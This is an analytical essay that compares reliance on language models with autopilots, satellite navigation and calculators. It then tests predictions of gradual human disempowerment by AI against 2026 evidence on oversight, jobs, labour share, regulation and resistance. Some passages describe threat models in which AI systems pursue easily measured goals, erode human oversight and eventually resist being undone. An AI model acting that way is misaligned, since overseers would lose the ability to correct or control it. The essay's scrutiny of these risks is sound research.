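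Other crews had lost their airspeed readings before and repeatedly failed to follow the procedure. Because those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators thought the risk was under control. A company whose AI seldom fails could likewise mistake a few lucky escapes for evidence that its staff can cope.

### How aviation keeps an unused skill alive

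MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real. Flying an airliner after an engine failure is similar. Pilots practise it in simulators, where a mistake endangers no one, and examiners check them regularly. A pilot who fails can't carry passengers until they have retrained and passed.

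The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airline pilots to practise a list of manoeuvres by hand. The list includes recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the two things the crew of Air France 447 failed to do. Airlines had until March 2019, almost ten years after the crash, to add much of this training.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding, encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals, and sometimes entire flights, by hand when the captain judges that conditions are suitable. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports the number. It also recommends unexpected exercises because familiar ones may not show how skilled a pilot is, which fits what happened in the 747 simulator.

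Reliance on autopilots could become self-reinforcing. An airline worried about its pilots' manual flying skills might tell them to leave the autopilot on, which would weaken those skills further. The FAA warns that policies requiring too much automation may weaken manual skills, but nobody seems to have measured how strong this feedback is. Mandatory practice limits it, because an airline can't respond to weak skills by letting pilots stop flying manually altogether.

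Airlines pay for this practice, and passengers pay through their fares. Suppose two pilots spend eight hours a year together in a simulator, at a total cost of $1,000 an hour. If they make 200 flights a year with 150 passengers each, the practice adds about 27 cents to each ticket. An airline can't undercut its rivals by skipping the training, because the rule applies to all of them. But if a law firm voluntarily has its lawyers draft some contracts without AI, rivals that don't do so could undercut it.

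### Satellite navigation and the memory for places

Drivers don't have to prove every year that they can read a map, and no law protects their sense of place if satellite navigation weakens it.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reports tests of 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes. The drivers could solve the mazes by learning where things lay in relation to landmarks or by memorising a series of turns. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use tended to rely less on landmarks and to draw worse maps of a maze afterwards. The correlations were weak, at about −0.2, so GPS use accounted for only about 5% of the differences between people.

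Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for another test. Those who had used GPS most in between had declined more on several measures. The strongest correlation was −0.68, but with so few people its confidence interval ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the link could be very strong or very weak. Dahmani and Bohbot hadn't planned this follow-up, and most of the original group had moved away or couldn't be reached.

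They argue that GPS caused the decline, rather than poor navigators simply using GPS more, because heavy users had not rated their own sense of direction any lower than lighter users rated theirs. But these self-ratings are a poor guide to how well people navigate. In one of the study's two mazes, people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse on the test of landmark memory, and in the other the ratings were unrelated to scores.

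Later research has only partly supported the theory. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, 2024) tested 822 Americans with a phone game that predicts real-life navigation ability, and found no link between their scores and their reliance on GPS. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues) reviewed 23 studies, 18 of which had results that could be combined.

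| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

People who use GPS seem to learn less about the places they pass through, but there is no good evidence that they get worse at finding their way. About 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. Some also measured what people learned while the device was giving directions, which is different from a lasting loss of ability.

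Age may matter too. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, drivers who used GPS more felt less sure of their sense of direction but did no worse on objective tests. One explanation in the paper is that these drivers learned to navigate before GPS was common. People who have used it since their first driving lesson may not show the same pattern.

*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how reliance on GPS could reinforce itself. People who doubt their sense of direction use GPS more, so they practise less, and may then have better reason to doubt it. No study has followed drivers closely enough to see whether this happens. Topete and colleagues also found that people used GPS differently depending on how well they knew an area. The feature they used most often was the estimate of journey time and traffic, which people can't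 get from knowing the streets, however well they remember them.

Losing the ability to find their way without satellite navigation does most drivers little harm. If their phone dies, they can follow road signs or ask someone, and at worst they arrive late. They therefore have little reason to practise, and the government has little reason to make them.

### Ships and aircraft without a satellite signal

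The US Navy had a stronger reason to keep its old methods, because an enemy can jam satellite signals or send false ones. The Naval Academy nevertheless stopped teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly over fears of attacks on GPS.

The academy could resume teaching celestial navigation fairly easily because international rules still required officers on larger merchant ships to learn it, so there were still teachers and textbooks. The Navy had reversed its decision after less than twenty years, when many of its older officers had been taught the skill. The first new lessons took only a few hours, though, which is enough to understand the method but hardly enough to become good at it.

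Jamming has since become a routine problem for airlines near war zones, including around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Middle East. Airliners carry inertial systems, which estimate their position from their own movements, and can also use radio beacons on the ground. Taxpayers and airlines pay for these backups. In the United States, the FAA has closed many of its older beacons but is keeping enough for aircraft to land safely if GPS fails.

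A backup to GPS only helps if it is available where the aircraft is going. In April 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month, because jamming had forced two of its aircraft to turn back and the airport's approach procedures relied on GPS. Flights resumed once the airport had an alternative. Pilots also need practice with the backup, and none of the 16 pilots in the 747 study had kept up their skills with the older kind of beacon.

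Ships' officers can check a satellite position against radar, landmarks and the depth of the water, but this takes attention. A false signal can look normal on the screen, so an officer who checks only when something seems wrong may do so too late.

### Calculators in the classroom

Calculators are the most encouraging of these precedents. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools in 1986, and Ellington combined another 54 in 2003. Margondai and colleagues report that both analyses found calculators improved pupils' problem-solving and operational skills (the ability to carry out calculations).

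However, Hembree and Dessart found that regular calculator use seemed to harm the basic skills of average pupils in the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Children of that age are still learning to do longer sums on paper, so a calculator may replace the practice they need. In Ellington's review, the clearest gains came when pupils could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests didn't allow calculators, the results were mixed but showed no overall harm.

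Pupils in the reviewed studies used calculators alongside ordinary maths lessons, so they still learned how the sums worked. The reviews therefore can't show what would happen if schools stopped teaching arithmetic. A trainee who has a language model draft every contract may never be taught how to draft one.

Many schools require pupils to do some work without a calculator. In England, pupils can't use one in the national tests at the end of primary school, or in one of the three papers of the maths exam they take at 16. Working without calculators takes lesson time and more effort from pupils. Such rules can also be relaxed. The SAT, which many American universities use for admissions, had a section without calculators from 2016, but the digital version that replaced it allows them throughout.

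Calculators almost completely destroyed engineers' skill at multiplying with slide rules. By the mid-1970s, manufacturers were giving up making slide rules. Hardly any engineer could go back to them today, but engineers haven't lost any power that matters, because they can buy calculators from many companies and check the answers.

### How language models differ

| | Autopilot | Satellite navigation | Calculator | Language model |
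|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | Flying an aircraft | Finding a position and a route | Calculation | Writing, programming, analysis and much else |
| Reliability | High in normal conditions | High unless someone interferes with the signal | Almost perfect if the user enters the right sum | Varies with the task, and errors can look convincing |
| Ease of checking | Compare several instruments | Look at signs, landmarks or radar | Estimate the answer or repeat the sum | Easy for code with good tests, hard for legal or business advice |
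| Speed of change | New aircraft types take years | Gradual | Gradual | New models every few months |
| Who can require practice | Aviation regulators | Regulators, for pilots and ships' officers | Schools and exam boards | Professional regulators, in licensed jobs |

The biggest difference between language models and these earlier tools is the range of tasks they can do. An accountant who forgets how to do long division can still read a balance sheet and question a client. If the same accountant uses a language model to prepare, explain and check the accounts, several related skills may weaken together, including the ones needed to notice a mistake.

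A common reason for thinking that language models are different, given by Margondai and colleagues, is that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left "the composition of thought" to people. They treat this as a hypothesis, and it is only partly true. A calculator doesn't choose which sum to do, but a flight management computer decides when an aircraft should start to descend, and satellite navigation chooses the route. Pilots and drivers can overrule these decisions but often don't. People can also use a language model without giving up judgement, for example by asking it to criticise a plan they have already written. How much judgement people hand over therefore depends on how they use the tool as well as what it can do.

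The comparison with autopilots can understate or overstate the risk of relying on language models. It can understate the risk because airline pilots learn to fly before they rely on automation, whereas junior lawyers and programmers may start with AI from their first day. Casner and colleagues warn that even their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold if training changes. The comparison can overstate the risk because a pilot has seconds to take over, while an insurer whose coding agent fails can usually wait a few hours or try another supplier.

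The aviation industry also learns from its failures unusually well. Investigators spent two years searching for Air France 447's flight recorders and published what they found. If a hundred companies each sign a slightly worse contract because nobody understood it, no one may ever investigate or even list the contracts.

Regulators would also have to move much faster than they did in aviation. In 1996 an FAA team warned about pilots' difficulties with automation, but the agency didn't publish its full guidance on managing the flight path until 2022. Pilots were still flying much the same kind of aircraft by then, whereas a rule about working without AI could be out of date before it took effect, because the models might have become reliable at the task it covered or workers might have started using them for a different one.

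### Could regulators require practice without AI?

Medicine, law and accounting already require licences, and many professional bodies require some training every year, to which they could add a few hours of work without AI. Software development and customer service mostly have no licences, so employers or their customers would have to insist on practice. An insurer, for example, might ask a software supplier to prove once a year that its staff can repair the program without AI.

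The 747 study suggests that giving a lawyer a contract with a hidden mistake, or a programmer a fault that nobody on the team had seen before, would probably be more useful practice than drafting standard clauses or typing code by hand. Those manual tasks would be a bit like using the control column, which the pilots could still do well. The exercises would have to change each time, or people would just learn the answers. People would also need proper training first, because they can't maintain a skill they never learned.

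An office doesn't need an expensive simulator for this practice, but it could still cost far more per customer than it does in aviation. If a lawyer spends five extra hours a month practicing that the firm could have billed at $300 an hour, the firm gives up $18,000 a year. Spread over 150 contracts, that is $120 each. A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring practice only in the skills that people would need to catch a dangerous error or keep an essential service running.

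*Cognitive Debt* cites a Gartner prediction that half of all organisations would require "AI-free" skills tests by 2026, but this doesn't show how many have done so. A test at a job interview would also do only part of what aviation's checks do, because someone who passes it could then go ten years without practising.

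## Gradual disempowerment predictions against the record

Pilots and drivers each handed over one kind of task, whereas gradual disempowerment would involve people handing over most of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how long that would take. The only dates in their paper come from a forecast they quote from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040.

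The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes shorter estimates, one of five to ten years and another of one to five years until people lose control for good. He thinks this point may already have passed.

"Gradual Disempowerment", published by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, describes how disempowerment would begin, and we can compare that description with almost two years of evidence. The theory as a whole is very hard to refute because it allows the point of no return to be in the past or in 2040. If people still run everything in 2030, its supporters can reply that the process is slow.

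### Which claims can be tested

Five of their claims are specific enough to check. Two other works add claims that concern work.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a failure in which AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they actually want. He gave no dates for changes in work. The years 2048 to 2050 appear in the discussion below the essay, but only as an illustration.

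*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives dates. In its scenario, by late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal.

| Claim | What had happened by December 2026 | Would an ordinary explanation predict the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition punishes firms that keep close human oversight | Some staff couldn't read everything their AI produced, but nobody had shown that careful firms lose business | Partly. People check any tool less as it gets more reliable |
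| People and firms stop investing in skills early | Junior hiring and computing enrolment fell, but radiology training didn't | Mostly. Interest rates, remote work and the end of a hiring boom could do much of this |
| Labour's share of income falls while growth looks healthy | Both happened in the United States | Yes. The share was already falling long before ChatGPT |
| Rules lag behind AI | The EU delayed important rules, while several US states passed new ones | Yes. Laws usually follow technology |
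| Companies use wealth from AI to weaken resistance | AI companies and investors spent heavily on politics, with mixed results | Yes. Rich industries lobbied long before AI |
| Easily measured goals crowd out what people want (Christiano) | Customers who gave up could make a chatbot look successful | Yes. Managers chased misleading targets before AI |
| AI takes some jobs, creates others and disrupts junior programming (*AI 2027*) | Junior programming jobs fell sharply | Partly. A weak job market would also hit beginners first |

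Most of the claims look at least partly right, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because ordinary explanations predict much the same things for 2026. The theory and these explanations differ mainly in what they predict for later years.

### Competition and human oversight

Firms may cut human oversight without any pressure from competitors, simply because it stops being worth the money.

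Suppose a law firm pays $300 to have each AI-drafted contract checked, and a serious mistake costs it $50,000. If one unchecked contract in 100 contains such a mistake, skipping the check costs $500 per contract on average, so the firm keeps checking. If better AI reduces the rate to one in 1,000, skipping the check costs only $50, and the firm drops this oversight solely because the AI improved.

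The competitive pressure becomes more worrying if clients can't trace a loss to a bad contract. The firm then pays nothing for its mistakes and saves $300 by not checking, however bad the AI is. A careful competitor has to charge more for a benefit its clients can't see. Mowshowitz adds that a reviewer who doesn't understand the AI's reasoning will mostly slow things down, and may get replaced for doing so.

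A proper test would follow firms that use the same AI with different amounts of human review and compare which gain customers. Nobody seems to have published one. Anthropic's engineers can't read everything their agents write, which shows that oversight is hard to maintain, but not that maintaining it loses business. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank restored some human work without obviously losing business to competitors, but two companies over about a year aren't enough evidence to settle the question.

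### Early cuts to skills and junior programmers

The claim about skills has been more accurate. Firms that adopted AI began employing fewer juniors while the models were still weak, and fewer Americans now study computing. But it isn't clear how much of either decline AI caused, and radiology training has grown to a record size.

Kokotajlo and colleagues were right about junior programmers, though the trend had started before they wrote. *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen from January 2026, shows employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 down 20% since late 2022. The data end in September 2025, more than a year before the date in the scenario. The payroll records give less support to the idea that other people are getting rich by managing AIs, since young workers' pay has hardly changed relative to older workers' pay.

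Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* gives a reason to doubt that AI was the main reason engineers struggled to find work, at least in 2025. A coding school said that engineers found it just as hard to get jobs in industries that banned AI tools. This evidence comes from one conversation, and firms that ban AI might still hire fewer juniors because they expect to allow it later. Still, it fits the explanation that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom were mostly responsible.

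Predicted events can also miss their dates and still happen later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the scenario's creators, estimated that AI had progressed at 58% to 66% of the speed they had described. At 65%, an event predicted for December 2026, 20 months after publication, would happen after about 31 months, in late 2027. That estimate covers only 2025, and progress in 2026 may have been faster.

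An independent *AI 2027 Tracker* lists the evidence for and against each prediction in the AI 2027 scenario, and what would change the verdict. A similar list for gradual disempowerment would require supporters of the idea to decide in advance what evidence would count against it.

### Labour's share of income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is all income earned from production in the country, including profits and rent. The share for the full year is likely to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. Axios reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter. Kulveit and colleagues warned of this combination, in which growth and apparent prosperity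 hide a loss of economic influence.

The 49.6% figure and the paper's "around 60%" are measured differently, so the gap between them does not show that workers have lost ten points. The paper uses a series from the Penn World Table, an international database, which also counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay for their labour. Suppose an economy earns $100, of which $50 goes to employees and $10 to the self-employed, and $6 of that $10 pays for their work rather than their equipment. Labour's share is 50% counting only employees and 56% counting everyone's work.

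Kulveit and colleagues also say this share has been remarkably stable for over a century, but the series they cite begins in 1950, and other measures have long been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour's share of output in most of the private economy, including an estimate for the self-employed.

| Period | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
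| Average for the 2020s, as of January 2026 | 55.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 54.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The figure for 2000 comes from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and the average for the 2020s and the 2025 figure come from Fortune (2026). The 2020s average is roughly eight points below the 2000 figure, out of eleven points lost since 2000, so AI can't explain most of the decline. A news report on GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other things.

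The decline seems to have sped up. From early 2000 to the second quarter of 2025, the share fell by about 0.4 points a year. Over the next five quarters it fell by 1.6 points, or about 1.3 a year. However, five quarters is a short period, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its figures. It first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9%, then lowered it to 52.8%. Its latest release calls the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest on record, so it must have since revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

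Economists disagree about AI's part in the recent fall. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom. Daco also noted that inflation driven by oil prices had cancelled out the rise in pay during the spring and summer. That squeeze fits a business-cycle explanation, since companies can raise prices faster than workers can negotiate raises. But an economist at the credit union Navy Federal told S&P Global (2026) that companies are investing so much in data centres that the returns go mainly to shareholders.

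Productivity figures support Daco's view. If AI were replacing workers fast enough to explain the fall in labour's share, output per hour should be rising unusually quickly. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than its average of 2.2% a year since late 2019. AI might still reduce labour's share in other ways, for example if workers who fear replacement stop asking for raises.

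Even if AI caused the entire fall in the labour share, it would mainly mean that workers had lost ground to owners. It wouldn't show that people were losing influence to machines, because profits go to shareholders, who are also people. Kulveit and colleagues don't think owners are safe in the long run. They cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But so far no one has shown that owners are losing control to AI. Consumer spending still helped drive growth in the third quarter, so the economy still serves human customers.

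Present wages can't settle the matter either. At the recent rate of decline, labour's share of income would take about four decades to reach zero. But Kulveit and colleagues include a simple graph in which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do everything. If that graph is right, a good decade for wages wouldn't rule out a later collapse.

### Rules that lag

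Employing a person brings obligations that using AI doesn't. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll taxes on most wages, which adds $6,120 to the cost of a worker earning $80,000. An employer that spends $80,000 on AI pays no such tax and has no minimum wage or working-hours rules to follow. Kulveit and colleagues call this a regulatory vacuum and expect it to speed up the replacement of people.

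Some US states have since begun to regulate AI developers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But these laws mostly address catastrophic accidents and misuse, and they don't prohibit an employer from replacing its whole accounts department with AI.

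The European Union's AI Act applies more directly to the workplace. Its rules for high-risk systems require human oversight of AI that selects job applicants or manages workers. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images, and that ban began on time in December 2026.

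Lawmakers can act quickly against a harm that nearly everyone finds disgusting, and slowly where a rule might hurt European companies' business. This fits the claim that rules lag behind technology, but governments have usually treated new technology this way. For example, cars were on the road for decades before most countries required seat belts.

### Money and politics

The most distinctive claim is that companies will use the money they make from AI to weaken the rules and attitudes that limit AI, and so make more money. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public opinion.

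Money from the AI industry helps fund political campaigns for both lighter and stricter AI regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

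It is less clear what the industry has gained from its spending. Many technology companies wanted Congress to block state AI regulation for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against this in July 2025. Five months later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it had wanted. New York's legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies lobbied against it, the governor signed a version with a maximum of $1 million. The law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

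The government has also shown that it can overrule a rich AI company, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

Public opinion hasn't moved the way the theory predicts, and if companies have been trying to make people comfortable with AI at work, they haven't had much success. In a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. An analysis by the jobs site Glassdoor, cited by S&P Global, found that mentions of AI in employees' reviews of their companies rose by 240% in a year and that the tone was turning negative.

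For the loop to be complete, weaker rules would also have to lead employers to delegate more work to language models, and the profits from that work would have to fund more lobbying. There is good evidence that companies spend on politics, some evidence that this spending weakens laws, and hardly any that weaker laws have led employers to delegate more. New York's smaller fine, for instance, has no obvious effect on whether a bank replaces its clerks.

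### Does the theory leave out resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios contain only *reinforcing feedback*, which makes a change grow, and no *corrective feedback*, which pushes back against it. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers of their own decline, whereas people have often fought technologies that threatened their living. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

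His paper, published in August 2026, also argues that countries will follow different paths. The EU protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government can control how companies use AI. For disempowerment to be global and permanent, as predicted, it would have to happen under all of these systems.

The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden change in society caused by people's expectation of powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. In this scenario, people who believe AI will take their jobs organise against it and so prevent the job losses. Anticipatory disinvestment also starts with an expectation, but acting on that expectation helps make it come true. The outcome may depend on whether employers or their workers act on the forecast first.

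Jedlička is a little unfair to the theory. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they propose remedies such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight. They expect these remedies to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

So far, though, the record supports Jedlička on the main point, since resistance has had effects. Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Several US states have passed laws despite industry opposition. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, predicted that opposition to data centres would become an issue in the 2026 US elections, and it did. Its scorekeepers marked the forecast only partly right, because it had also predicted an effect on the results.

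### Whether resistance gets weaker or stronger

The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance works today because companies and governments still need people. The writers could stop production because studios had no other way to get good scripts. If AI could write them, the same strike might fail, as the British miners' strike of 1984 did. Christiano went further in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that if AI systems eventually do almost everything, people won't be able to undo the change, because nearly all those in a position to act would be AI systems that didn't want it undone.

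A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let x be the share of all work that AI does. Each year, x changes by:

x × (a − b × (1 − x))

Here a is the strength of the forces increasing reliance on AI, and b is the strength of resistance. Multiplying b by (1 − x), the share of work that people still do, weakens resistance as people lose leverage. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5 (both invented), resistance wins as long as AI does less than 60% of the work. With the same a and b, AI's share falls by four points a year when it is at 40% but rises by three and a half points a year when it is at 70%. People in a country could therefore see resistance succeed for years, conclude that the danger was exaggerated, and then pass the point where resistance stops working.

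Jedlička would presumably object that resistance gets *stronger* as more people lose their jobs. Multiplying b by x instead represents this. AI's share then rises to 40% and stays there without a takeover, because above that level the backlash outweighs the pressure to delegate.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on where people's power comes from. The first version fits strikes, which depend on employers being unable to replace the workers. It doesn't fit voting, at least while elections are fair, because unemployed people can still vote. AI companies need land, electricity and planning permission for data centres, so local opponents gain bargaining power as the industry expands, unless a national government overrules them.

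Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the argument that displaced workers could vote for a generous public income funded by taxes on AI. Those incomes would be safe only as long as a state that no longer needed the workers' taxes kept paying. The workers would still have their votes, so the outcome would depend on whether elections still constrained the state.

Competition between countries also weakens the argument from diversity. If one country limits AI and its economy falls behind, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. As a mild example, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI partly to help European companies compete.

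Jedlička admits that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. This is sensible, since revolutions have often surprised even the people who took part in them. But it makes his account about as hard to refute as the one he criticises, because a decade without a revolt would be consistent with both.

### Which of the proposed measures exist

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring disempowerment directly. Two years later, hardly any of their new measures exist as regular public statistics.

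| Proposed measure | Who seems to measure it now |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Government statisticians, regularly |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Nobody |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | Nobody, though AI companies study decisions within their own tools |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Nobody in public |
| Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with others | Nobody regularly, though existing industry statistics would allow it |
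| Share of popular content that people made | Researchers, in occasional studies |
| Close relationships between people and AI | Pollsters, in occasional surveys |
| Complexity of laws | Researchers can count words and cross-references, but these don't reveal AI's role |

AI's share of GDP is hard to define. Suppose a lawyer sells a contract for $1,000 and pays $5 for the AI that drafted it. By price, AI accounts for 0.5% of the value. If the lawyer could have written only half as many contracts without AI, it arguably accounts for half. National accounts record the $5 as a business expense and the AI company's profit as a return on capital. They would show a very small role for AI even if it wrote every contract in the country, as long as competition kept AI cheap.

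Statistics on AI investment don't fill this gap. They show how much people spend *on* AI, not how much money AI spends.

Unsupervised spending should be easier to measure, because every payment leaves a record. Visa and Mastercard have both built systems that can identify purchases by AI agents. Measuring unsupervised spending would also require data on whether a person approved each purchase, and approval can involve very little review. A manager who approves 200 orders in ten minutes spends an average of three seconds on each. A useful statistic would therefore also need the override rates and decision times that Boudreaux suggests tracking.

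The US Census Bureau could ask firms in its business survey whether AI can spend their money without a person's approval and, if so, up to what amount. If the share of firms allowing this rose quickly and the limits kept going up, researchers would have direct evidence that companies were handing AI economic decisions as well as labour.
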